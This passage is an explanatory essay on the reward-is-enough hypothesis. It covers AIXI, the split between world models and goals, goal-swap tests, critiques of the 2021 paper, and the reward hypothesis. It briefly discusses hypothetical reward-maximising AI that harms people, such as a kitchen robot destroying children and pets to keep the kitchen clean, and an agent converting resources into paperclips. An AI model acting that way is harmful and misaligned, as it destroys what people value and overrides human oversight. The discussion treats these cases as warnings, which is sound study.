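# The reward-is-enough hypothesis, and whether an agent's objective decides what it learns

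## Rewards, world models and the idea of a replaceable goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a learner can come to act well through trial and error, guided only by a numerical signal called reward. In 2021 four researchers proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Even if the hypothesis is right, it leaves open what a reward-maximising learner would know. The learner might acquire a general understanding of its surroundings, or it might learn only what it needs to maximise reward.

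### A courier in a new town

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures progress towards the agent's goal. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the carrot-and-stick approach, since the agent starts out knowing neither the structure of the environment nor the goal and has to work out from the reward what to do.

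Suppose a courier who is new to a town has one regular job, taking a parcel by bicycle from the depot to a bakery across the river. She loses a point for every minute on the road and gains 20 points when the baker signs for the parcel. She can take the old bridge or the ring road. The bridge route takes 6 minutes, except on one trip in four, when the bridge is raised for a boat and the trip takes 14. The ring road always takes 10 minutes.

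Her return is the total reward over the trip, which is 14 on a good run over the bridge, 6 on a bad one and 10 by the ring road. (In longer problems agents usually discount, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by something like 0.99 to the power *k*, so a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now.) A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what she has observed, such as "always take the bridge". The value function gives the expected return from a given situation under a given policy. At the depot the bridge policy has a value of 12, against 10 for the ring road. Two minutes later, in front of a raised bridge, its value has fallen to 8, because the 20 points are still to come but the trip will take another 12 minutes.

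A courier's world model is knowledge that predicts what will happen next for each action she might take, such as that this turn leads to the river or that the bridge will be down three times in four. Planning means using the model to work out a policy in advance, by simulating possible trips and comparing their returns. Leike distinguishes model-based methods, which learn a model and plan inside it, from model-free methods, which learn a policy or a value function directly and tend to need more data but less computation. A model-free courier would know that the bridge is worth 12 and the ring road 10, but might not know why.

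Suppose the baker instead gives one point if the parcel arrives within 12 minutes and nothing otherwise. The bridge is now worth 0.75 and the ring road 1, so the courier should switch to the ring road. A courier with a world model can work this out without making another trip, but the model-free courier can't, because the numbers 12 and 10 aren't enough to tell which route is now better.

### Knowledge in one part, the goal in another

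This example divides the agent into two parts, knowledge of the world and a goal, which planning combines into a policy. Researchers often build this division into their definitions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define the environment without a reward, as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) assumes that the dynamics don't depend directly on the task once the action is fixed, just as the bridge goes up for boats however the courier is paid.

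In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, the split has been proved for one family of problems. When the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic, the best controller consists of a filter that estimates the system's state from noisy measurements and a rule that acts on the estimate as if it were exact. The costs affect only the rule. Zhu describes this result, known as the separation principle, which holds only under those assumptions.

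AIXI carries the same split over to an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. If one knew the true probabilities with which the environment responds, finding the best policy would be a matter of planning alone. One doesn't, so in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* Hutter puts a weighted mixture of all computable environments in their place and leaves the rest of the rational agent as it was. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result in one line:

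$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *k* is the present step, *m* is the last step of the agent's life, and *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. In the rightmost sum, *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and each program *q* is a possible model of the world. Given the agent's actions, *q* outputs the observations and rewards that follow. The sum includes every program whose output matches both the record so far and the particular future being considered. Each program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves its weight.

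For the courier, one program might raise the bridge in a pattern that fits every trip she has made. A longer program might do the same until next March and then leave the bridge up for good. Both fit her log, so both remain, but the shorter one has more weight. A program in which the bridge is always down is eliminated the first time she finds it up, and this elimination is the only way AIXI learns.

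The alternating maxima and sums on the left are the planner. It goes through every action, averages over the possible responses, and repeats this for each later step to the end of the agent's life. The bracket between the planner and the predictor is the total future reward, which is where the reward enters as a goal.

The return in the AIXI equation therefore looks easy to replace. If the bracket held the number of different streets visited instead, the sum over programs would stay the same. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let any continuous "utility function", a score for whole histories, replace the return, and they prove that an optimal policy still exists. Laurent Orseau had already defined a "utility agent" in 2011, with the ordinary reward agent as the special case whose utility is the latest reward in the history. Aslanides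 (2017) implemented a family of such agents in *AIXIjs*, and some of them differ only in the line of code that defines the utility. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) likewise treats the predictor and the planner as separate components and then combines them.

Replacing the goal is not quite as simple as the equation suggests, because *r* also appears on the right-hand side, where the programs print rewards along with observations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly includes reward functions among AIXI's hypotheses about the world. Once the goal has changed, the old reward becomes another sensor reading, but it can still be important. In the simulated maze that Aslanides built, only the reward distinguishes a tile with a reward dispenser from an empty one, so an agent without that signal could never find out where the dispenser is.

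A program that models the environment may stop producing output, which leaves the history unfinished. On the usual reading, the agent then earns no more reward. With an arbitrary utility function, someone has to decide what an unfinished history is worth, and Wyeth and Hutter spend much of their paper on that choice. Separating the world model from the goal is also a design decision. The universal agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) predicts its own returns instead of modelling the environment, so its goal is built into its predictions.

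### The towpath

AIXI's predictor doesn't refer to the goal, but the goal still affects what it learns. The agent chooses its actions to get reward, and the observations that follow from those actions determine which programs are eliminated.

Suppose a towpath behind the railway, which the courier has never ridden, would get her to the bakery in 5 minutes. After fifty trips over the bridge, her estimate of 12 is very accurate, but she has learned nothing about the towpath. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Trying the path means giving up points she could have had for certain, and as Leike notes, exploration can also lead into traps from which the agent cannot recover.

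Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not that of actions it doesn't take. They then construct a case in which it never learns the value of those other actions. For a policy such as "always take the bridge", they add to the mixture an environment that behaves as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure. They give this environment a large initial weight. While the agent follows the policy, the added environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other.

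Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small number of one's choosing. As long as the agent follows the policy, the construction keeps the probability of the punishing environment at 1/(1+ε). Leaving the policy can then be worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, so the agent stays as long as it expects more than ε from staying. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives about 99% probability to a punishment that no observation has supported, and it follows the policy as long as it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior (a prior is the set of weights given to possible environments before any experience).

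This is an adversarial construction, and Leike and Hutter add that an extra exploration component can reduce the problem. But the problem also occurs in a running program. Aslanides gave an agent a high initial probability that the neighbouring squares of its maze were traps with a penalty of 5 points a step forever, while the penalty for waiting was 1. The maze had no traps, but the agent sat in its corner for the whole run. A passive learner would overcome such a bias given enough data, but this agent chose its own data and never collected any that would correct it.

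Changing only an agent's utility function changes what it learns. Aslanides ran agents for 200 steps in a 10-by-10 maze, 50 times each. One got its utility from reducing the uncertainty in its own beliefs, and it visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles on average. Two others got theirs from observations they had assigned a low probability, and they visited 86.9% and 72.7%, though Aslanides suspects that the planner handled the last agent's utility function badly. When he put a source of random noise beside the starting point, those two stood and watched it. An agent's initial model also affects how much it explores. When the dispenser's position was the one thing the uncertainty-reducing agent didn't know, it visited only 77.2% of the tiles, because once it had found the dispenser it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random.

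In that simpler setting, the two noise-watching agents also collected more reward than the agent whose goal was reward. It helps explain this that the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, but Aslanides had expected the reward agent to do best, could not account for so large a gap, and left it as an open problem. These small simulations therefore call for some caution. The theory is firmer. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an agent that seeks information also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which reward-seeking AIXI generally fails to do.

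### Three routes from objective to knowledge

In AIXI, the goal affects what the agent knows only through the experience the agent chooses. This is because each program it uses to model the environment must reproduce every observation, whether or not it is relevant to reward, and the agent keeps its entire history. Practical learners have neither property, so their objective can also affect which errors training corrects and what they keep with limited capacity.

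Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce some measured error, so training doesn't correct errors that the measure doesn't capture. A courier who checks her beliefs only against her average return, for example, could believe that the bridge trip always takes 8 minutes. None of her trips has taken 8 minutes, but the belief gives the bridge a value of 12, which is exactly right, so comparing average returns will never correct it. A model has the property of value equivalence if it gets the values right for a chosen set of policies and value functions, whether or not it predicts events correctly. Designers sometimes want something like this, and Zhu notes that they may optimise a model for decision-making rather than for prediction accuracy alone.

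An agent with limited capacity has to leave things out of its model even if it has observed everything, and what it keeps will probably be whatever serves its current goal. Zhu argues more generally that a model captures selected properties relevant to its purpose and need not reproduce every detail. Richens and colleagues add that an agent with modest success rates or short horizons can manage with a sparse model of the common transitions.

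These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. A courier who can't say how often the bridge goes up may never have ridden that way, may have checked her estimates only against averages, or may have run out of paper for her notes. More varied trips would help only in the first case.

### The goal swap

The test for whether knowledge reaches beyond the goal that produced it is the goal swap. One gives an agent, or a planner that uses its world model, a new goal and no new experience of the world, and then looks at how well it does. The baker's deadline was a goal swap. Three couriers who all take the bridge under the old pay scheme come out of it differently:

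| What the courier knows | Old job: points for speed | New job: arrive within 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is worth 12, the ring road 10 | Takes the bridge, rightly | Has nothing to go on |
| The bridge always takes 8 minutes, the ring road 10 | Takes the bridge, rightly | Rates both as certain to succeed, wrongly |
| The bridge takes 6 minutes, or 14 one time in four; the ring road 10 | Takes the bridge, rightly | Takes the ring road, rightly |

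No amount of watching them do the old job would have separated the three.

The new goal has to require knowledge that the old one did not. Raising the fee for a delivery from 20 points to 30 would leave all three on the bridge and reveal nothing. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because an agent may have the relevant knowledge in a form it cannot use for the new task. The ban on new experience also has to be strict. If the courier rides for a week under the new pay scheme and then does well, she has shown that she can learn the new job, but not what she knew about the town beforehand.

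## The 2021 proposal that reward is enough

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception, parsing sentences or predicting words for language, and finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI company DeepMind proposed replacing all of these objectives with one. The paper, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, contains no experiments or theorems, and a lecturer at McGill University describes it in course slides as a thought experiment.

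The hypothesis in "Reward is enough" is that an agent's intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and memory, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they help the agent get as much reward as possible. On this view, a squirrel has a good memory because remembering where its nuts are helps it eat more.

Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities will appear even when nobody rewards them directly and the agent is only pursuing some ordinary goal such as food. They set aside the trivial version of this idea, that one can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for every object the agent names correctly. They also distinguish their claim from the older reward hypothesis, that every goal can be expressed as maximising accumulated scalar reward. Even if some goals can't be expressed that way, one that can might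 still be enough to produce intelligence.

### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and a great many pebbles

The squirrel's reward is the absence of hunger. To keep hunger down, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff other squirrels so they don't steal the nuts. Handling a nut is complicated on its own, since the squirrel may be standing on a wet branch in the wind, and nuts vary in size and shape.

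The kitchen robot gets a reward that measures cleanliness, for example as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. Silver and colleagues argue that it would need to perceive dirt through clutter and glare, and remember where the utensils go. It would also need language to predict messes from what people say, and enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

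In the paper's most extreme example, an agent gets one point each time it collects a round pebble, a reward chosen because it looks so harmless. To do this well, the agent may have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how waves and tides move stones. To do it very well, it may have to persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent better tools, or found a pebble-collecting company.

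Silver and colleagues see three advantages in explaining abilities this way. First, it explains why an ability exists. An animal learns to distinguish crocodiles from logs so that it doesn't get eaten, whereas a researcher who starts from the classification task can't explain why anyone would want to perform it. Second, it can cover aspects of an ability that are hard to formalise, such as calming an angry aggressor, which is part of social intelligence. Third, it removes the problem of combining separately built abilities, because abilities learned in pursuit of one goal already work together. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward for winning.

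### What the agent would know

Silver and colleagues define knowledge as any information inside the agent, whether it is in the parameters for selecting actions, predicting reward or predicting future observations. By this definition, the courier who knows only that the bridge is worth 12 and the ring road 10 has knowledge, and so does the courier who knows how often the bridge goes up. Reward could therefore be enough for an agent to gain knowledge in their sense, even if the agent learned nothing it could use for a new goal.

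Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a different objection to the definition: an agent can have a lot of false or irrelevant information and still act reasonably well. Adding the words "true" and "relevant" would help, but what is relevant depends on the task and the environment, and Glukhov thinks this brings back the specialised problems. Silver and colleagues could accept his point, since they expect an agent to learn whatever it needs to maximise its reward, but they would then also have to accept that the reward helps to decide what the agent knows.

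Some knowledge has to be innate. A newborn gazelle that meets a lion has no time to learn about lions. But most of what an agent might need to know depends on its circumstances. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face polar bears or lions, build with ice or with mud, hunt or farm, go blind or go deaf. In rich environments, this potential knowledge far exceeds any agent's capacity, so the agent has to learn what is useful in its own life.

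"Reward is enough" makes the same argument about language. The paper already counted predicting the next word over a large body of text as a significant success, because one objective had made progress on many problems that linguists and engineers used to study separately. But it suggested that this objective might not produce the full ability. People use language together with sight and gesture to get things done, and what is worth saying depends on the speaker. A miner needs words for the stability of rock, for example, and a farmer for the fertility of soil. New situations, such as an unfamiliar disease or a rival with a new grievance, may also call for language that no existing text contains. An agent that understands "danger" avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" gets a dog to bring things nearer, so reward would favour both comprehension and speech.

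Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Researchers sometimes measure this over a set of environments with different goals. Silver and colleagues instead consider one agent with one reward in one complex environment, and argue that if it lives long enough it will face a vast variety of subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. They similarly reinterpret generalisation as carrying experience from past states to future states of the same environment.

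This flexibility is narrower than the kind a goal swap tests, because every subgoal of the pebble collector is a means of collecting pebbles. It may learn to persuade people, since people can carry pebbles, but it has no reason to learn what they like to eat unless that helps persuade them.

### A claim about the problem and a claim about learners

The hypothesis concerns an agent that already maximises reward well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and Silver and colleagues leave open how it came to do so. They separately conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence when placed in complex environments. Unlike the hypothesis, this conjecture suggests a way to build an intelligent agent.

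In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen José Hanson asked Sutton why the paper had so little about how agents make models. Sutton answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He added that reward is enough to drive the creation of the model, because an agent needs a model to get reward. But agents don't always need one. The model-free courier earns her 12 points without a model, and Silver and colleagues themselves list model-free learning among the ways to maximise reward.

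The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. The best possible pebble collector might be a brilliant engineer, while every learner we could build never gets beyond picking up stones from the nearest beach. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they concede that learning fails in some constructed environments. (An agent's starting beliefs can also make learning fail, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.) As evidence for the conjecture, they cite AlphaZero, agents that learned Atari games from the score, and robot arms that learned to regrasp and track objects from a reward for successful grips. They admit that these agents' tasks are far narrower than anything an animal faces.

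"Reward is enough" also doesn't claim that an agent must learn from reward alone. "Enough" describes the objective, so the agent can use any other signal it receives. It may predict observations or watch other agents, for example, if that helps it get more reward later.

### The argument, step by step

One can lay the case out like this:

1. In a rich environment, how much reward an agent gets depends on how well it perceives, remembers, plans, communicates and so on.
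2. Behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore display these abilities.
3. The same is true for many different rewards, including very simple ones.
4. So a single reward is enough to account for the abilities, without a separate objective for each.
5. Learning agents can in practice come close to maximising reward in rich environments.
6. So a learning agent with a single reward can become generally intelligent.

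The first four steps make up the hypothesis and the last two the conjecture. The simplest way to test the hypothesis is to hold the environment fixed and give the agent the same reward *c* at every step, whatever it does. With a discount factor *γ*, its return is *c*/(1 − *γ*) under every policy, so every policy is optimal. However rich the environment, lying still would maximise the agent's reward.

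So a rich environment isn't sufficient, and the argument needs a condition that relates the environment to the reward. For an ability *A*, one can compare the best return that any policy achieves with the best return available to policies that do without *A*:

$$\Delta_A = \max_{\pi} V(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi\ \text{without}\ A} V(\pi)$$

Here *V*(*π*) is the expected return of policy *π*. If the gap is above zero, an optimal agent must have the ability, and so must any agent that falls short of the optimum by less than the gap. If the gap is zero, an optimal agent may or may not have the ability. Under a constant reward, the gap is zero for every ability.

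In the courier example, the gap changes with the reward even though the town stays the same. If we ignore the towpath, the relevant ability is finding her way over the bridge. When she is rewarded for speed, her best score is 12 with this ability and 10 without it, so the gap is 2. When she instead gets one point for arriving within 12 minutes, the ring road earns her the full point and the bridge only 0.75, so the gap is zero and she doesn't need to know the way over the bridge.

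The pebble example depends on such details too. The agent gets a point for each pebble, so it can always gain more. If it got a point for only the first pebble, picking up one pebble on a beach would be enough. The discount matters as well. If a future reward shrinks by 1% per step, a pebble that the agent's company delivers ten thousand steps from now is worth about 10⁻⁴⁴ of a pebble today, so the agent would have no good reason to found the company.

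Glukhov points out that a kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that causes mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This counts against the claim that a behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must" yield perception, language and social intelligence, because an empty kitchen stays clean and the robot would have nobody to persuade. People usually take such stories as warnings about badly chosen goals. That reading doesn't challenge the hypothesis, since a robot that could do this would be alarmingly capable.

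Silver and colleagues claim that many rewards would be enough, but not that every reward would. This is plausible for rewards that always leave room for improvement in a world full of obstacles. But they give no way to tell in advance which combinations of reward and environment would work. If a "rich" environment simply means one in which getting reward takes intelligence, the first step of the argument assumes what the fourth step concludes.

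### Similar minds or different ones

Silver and colleagues make two claims about the choice of reward that seem to conflict. The first is that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to this choice. A squirrel that maximised survival time or minimised pain would still have to perceive, move about and handle things, and so would a kitchen robot that maximised a healthy-eating index or its owner's approval. The second is that different rewards in different environments give rise to different forms of intelligence, with abilities as distinct as echolocation in bats, whale song, and tool use in chimpanzees, which can't be ranked against each other.

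The examples don't show which claim is nearer the truth, because a bat and a whale differ in much more than their rewards. They live in different places and have different bodies, and Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment. Finding out what the reward contributes would require changing the reward and keeping everything else the same.

Both claims could hold if different rewards call for the same broad abilities but different specific knowledge. A pebble collector and an acorn collector on the same island would both need to see, navigate, remember and plan, but one would know about tides and the other about oaks. Limited capacity supports this, since each collector will do best to keep the knowledge that helps it earn reward. Silver and colleagues, however, apply the limit to differences in circumstances, such as living in the Arctic or Africa, rather than differences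 in reward.

One can test this reading by giving the pebble collector the acorn collector's goal. It should do badly at first and then learn fast, whereas in a strict goal swap it would just do badly.

I would be wrong, though, to treat the border between abilities and knowledge as sharp.

Telling a round pebble from a gull's egg takes both perception and knowledge of pebbles and eggs. Silver and colleagues themselves say that an agent in the Arctic needs to classify ice and polar bears, while one in Africa needs to classify savannah and lions. The more specific an ability is, the less reason there is to expect two different rewards to produce it.

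### Why prediction, imitation and old data would fall short

Silver and colleagues consider several alternatives to reward, including prediction. Predicting observations, or finding patterns in them more generally, may help an agent understand its experience, but it doesn't give the agent a way to choose an action. A courier who could perfectly predict conditions on a bridge would still need some other basis for choosing between the bakery and the cinema. Silver and colleagues conclude that prediction alone can't be enough for goal-directed intelligence.

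That is right about behaviour, but it doesn't show that prediction is not enough for acquiring knowledge. An agent could learn a world model by prediction alone and then get its goal from a planner, as AIXI's separation of knowledge from goals suggests.

"Reward is enough" argues that a system trained to imitate people can't be expected to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, or to discover behaviour that no person has shown. The paper accepts that learning by observation matters. A baby watches its mother without a record of her muscle movements, and a person may get the idea of a bridge from a log that has fallen across a stream. But the paper argues that a reward-maximising agent can be expected to learn in this way because doing so increases its reward.

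"Reward is enough" illustrates the limits of learning from large collections of recorded experience with a data-set of squirrels collecting nuts, which is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. A learner may generalise from the recordings, but in a complex environment it will do so imperfectly, and the recordings may have almost no chance of containing the data it most needs. An agent that acts for itself can test the weakest part of its knowledge by gathering new experience.

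### Whether the hypothesis says anything

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure the achievement of goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares them to the doctor in Molière who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

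Sutton comes close to granting this. He told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If that were the whole hypothesis, Roitblat would be right. But the hypothesis also includes the claim that maximising one reward takes perception, memory, language and the rest, which doesn't follow from any definition and is false for the constant reward and the single pebble. The better complaint is that Silver and colleagues leave this claim unmeasured and support it with examples that rely heavily on the word "presumably".

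Roitblat also warns against assuming that every feature exists for a purpose. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces that result from building with arches, but artists have decorated them so well that the building can seem designed around them. Similarly, an animal may have an ability that brings it no reward but is a side effect of one that does, and it would be a mistake to understand that ability as serving reward. Silver and colleagues don't answer this objection in the paper. They could only look at each ability and ask whether the animal would do worse without it.

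Roitblat also argues that reward selects among actions and can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly or use sonar. But the mouse's body counts as part of its environment, so the hypothesis predicts only that a reward-maximising mouse will do as well in a cave as a mouse can. A few simple actions can also combine into a great many behaviours, as letters combine into books. Roitblat's stronger point is that people chose AlphaZero's possible moves, gave it the rules and supplied its search method. In practice, designers contribute a good deal before reward has any effect, and a learner's success doesn't show how much was due to their work and how much to reward.

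### Behaviourism and economic man

Behaviourism, the school of psychology that B. F. Skinner made famous, explained behaviour by an animal's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs because it lets an agent construct and use internal state. Glukhov replies that Skinner never denied internal states, but thought them secondary or out of reach and explained behaviour by the environment and the history of reinforcement. Glukhov matches stimuli to states, responses to actions and reinforcement to reward, and calls the hypothesis a more limited reincarnation of radical behaviourism.

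Sutton told Hanson that he had not studied the old controversy over behaviourism carefully, but that the label obviously didn't fit, because his field studies the algorithms inside the mind. That is a good defence of reinforcement learning as a field but a weaker defence of the hypothesis. The hypothesis does resemble Skinner's behaviourism, because it deliberately leaves the agent's internal workings unspecified and explains its abilities by what the environment rewards.

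The resemblance matters because the linguist Noam Chomsky's objection to Skinner's account of language also applies to the 2021 hypothesis whenever someone uses it to explain a person's behaviour after the fact. As Roitblat recalls, Chomsky pointed out that a person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", but might equally say "hideous" or suggest lunch. Skinner had to assume that some feature of the painting had been tied to a reward for whichever remark the person made, and he couldn't say which feature. An explanation that fits every possible remark can't predict which one the person will make.

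Glukhov's second comparison is with *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person of economic theory who always maximises wealth. He gives two examples of behaviour that doesn't fit this model. Innovators keep innovating although the typical one can probably expect to gain little or nothing from it, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. People also commit crimes even when lawful work would have earned them more over a lifetime.

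Both cases count against the idea that people maximise money, which Silver and colleagues never claimed. The squirrel in their example maximises satiation, and a person might maximise a signal that includes pride, excitement or the regard of friends. Sutton doesn't mind the charge of reductionism. He says we are used to being made of atoms and could get used to being very complicated reward maximisers in a very complicated world.

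### How far the word "reward" can stretch

But once reward may include pride and excitement, it's hard to think of a behaviour that couldn't be a case of maximising it. Hanson told Sutton about experiments from the 1970s in which animals had learned to press a lever for food. When given a bowl of free food at the back of the cage, they ignored it and kept pressing the lever. They ate from the bowl when the lever was locked, then went back to check whether it had been unlocked. One can explain this by adding a reward for working, but one could also have explained the opposite result by leaving that reward out.

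Sutton answered that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include intrinsic motivation, meaning that we value understanding the world separately from benefits such as food and drink. He wasn't sure whether this makes reward multi-dimensional, and said he would keep a single number as his null hypothesis for as long as he could. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue for representing reward with several numbers in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

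*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes the difficulty as a choice between external and internal rewards. External rewards, such as marshmallows or points in a game, are easy to count, but people care about them to different degrees. A child who dislikes marshmallows will look unintelligent in a test that rewards children with marshmallows. Internal rewards fit behaviour much better, but nobody can measure how much of them a person has received, so they can explain what has happened but don't allow a direct test.

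For machines this problem is much smaller. The designer of an artificial agent writes down the reward before training begins and can't revise it afterwards to suit the result. For animals, Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution supplied internal rewards that serve reproductive success. This limits which rewards one can propose, since a reward for curiosity, for example, should have helped the animal's ancestors leave offspring. The limit isn't very strict, because evolutionary explanations of this kind are easy to invent, as the spandrels example was meant to show.

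Rewarding an agent for understanding also makes it harder to distinguish reward maximisation from its alternatives. In Aslanides' maze, an agent that got its utility from reducing its own uncertainty explored almost everything it could reach. This could be called a success for reward maximisation, though an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge will naturally gain it. Results from curious agents don't test the interesting claim, which is that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will gain knowledge too.

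### From one reward to a reward the user can change

Silver and Sutton, who wrote the 2021 paper with two others, returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, because knowledge drawn from human data is approaching its limit in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They restate the hypothesis in a footnote, adding that the environment may include people and the reward may be based on human feedback.

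In the main text they are more reserved than they were in 2021. They say there is an argument that a single reward, optimised very effectively, may be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they grant that pursuing a single reward doesn't seem, on the surface, to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. An agent trained to collect pebbles might be generally intelligent and still be no use to someone who wants to learn Spanish.

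Silver and Sutton's solution is to let the user shape the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, on exam results. The user's satisfaction would be used to adjust the network, so there would be two levels of optimisation, with user feedback at the top and measurable signals from the world at the bottom. Silver and Sutton note that one can view the feedback as the single overall reward, which keeps the 2021 position formally intact. In practice the agent would face a new goal each time the user asked for something else, and would benefit greatly from knowledge it could carry between goals. They propose that it build a world model that also predicts reward.

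Silver and Sutton want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from the consequences of an action. An expert who approves a cake recipe on paper has prejudged it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward. They argue that a system that learns only from prejudgements can't find better strategies that the experts fail to appreciate.

They also offer something like a reply to Glukhov's murderous kitchen robot. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, they say, the reward could change in response to signs of human concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that this would not guarantee perfect alignment. Glukhov had argued that a person outside the robot would always have to supply the constraints, and they now propose more or less that, with the user's feedback at the top level.

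Silver and Sutton also concede that agents that learned from reward in simulators, though they beat people at Go, poker and many video games, didn't move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Systems trained on human data did learn to handle a broad range of problems. In their view, though, the field's shift to human data lost the agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, and they expect the next generation of agents to combine that ability with breadth.

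By 2026 Sutton had his own venture, Oak Lab, and Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) gives a reported figure of about one billion dollars for the company's first funding round, which it calls the largest ever for a European start-up. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the plan as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor in the company, so its statement that Silver "is proving" the approach is best read as a hope.

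The plan is stricter than anything in the 2025 paper. Silver and Sutton's leading example from mathematics there is AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million formal proofs by reinforcement learning and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A learner that became broadly capable without starting from human examples would be much better evidence for the 2021 conjecture than the games and robot arms available at the time.

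## Goals that a reward signal cannot express

The pebble collector's goal is easy to write as a reward of one point per pebble. In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis neither depends on the claim that every goal can be expressed as a reward nor follows from it. Even if every goal could be expressed this way, maximising the reward might take only a narrow skill.

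*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) connects reward to intelligence through John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right, and if every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then anyone who solves reinforcement learning has also built AI. Sutton used McCarthy's definition in his AIhub interview. When Hanson suggested that this meant an agent maximising reward in some general context becomes generally intelligent, Sutton called the summary "not unfair".

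### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the reward hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. (Precup and Singh, who worked on this paper, also co-wrote "Reward is enough".) Alice writes a reward function for a task she has in mind, and Bob maximises it. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on history.

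Alice can state her task in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward has to make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. She can rank policies, for example the bridge above the ring road and the ring road above staying in bed, and the reward has to give them returns in that order. Or she can rank trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. Either ranking can leave some policies or trajectories out.

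Abel and colleagues use sets and rankings because naming one best policy leaves open how the other policies compare. In a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, for example, the task "reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still forever.

A designer can specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. This tends to happen when the designer wants very different returns for policies that behave almost alike.

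### The same action in both states

Suppose the world has two states, 1 and 2, and Bob alternates between them whatever he does. In each state he picks action *a* or action *b*. Alice wants him to take the same action in both states and doesn't mind which, so "*a* in both" and "*b* in both" are acceptable and the two mixed policies are not. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image, where Bob must take a different action in each state.)

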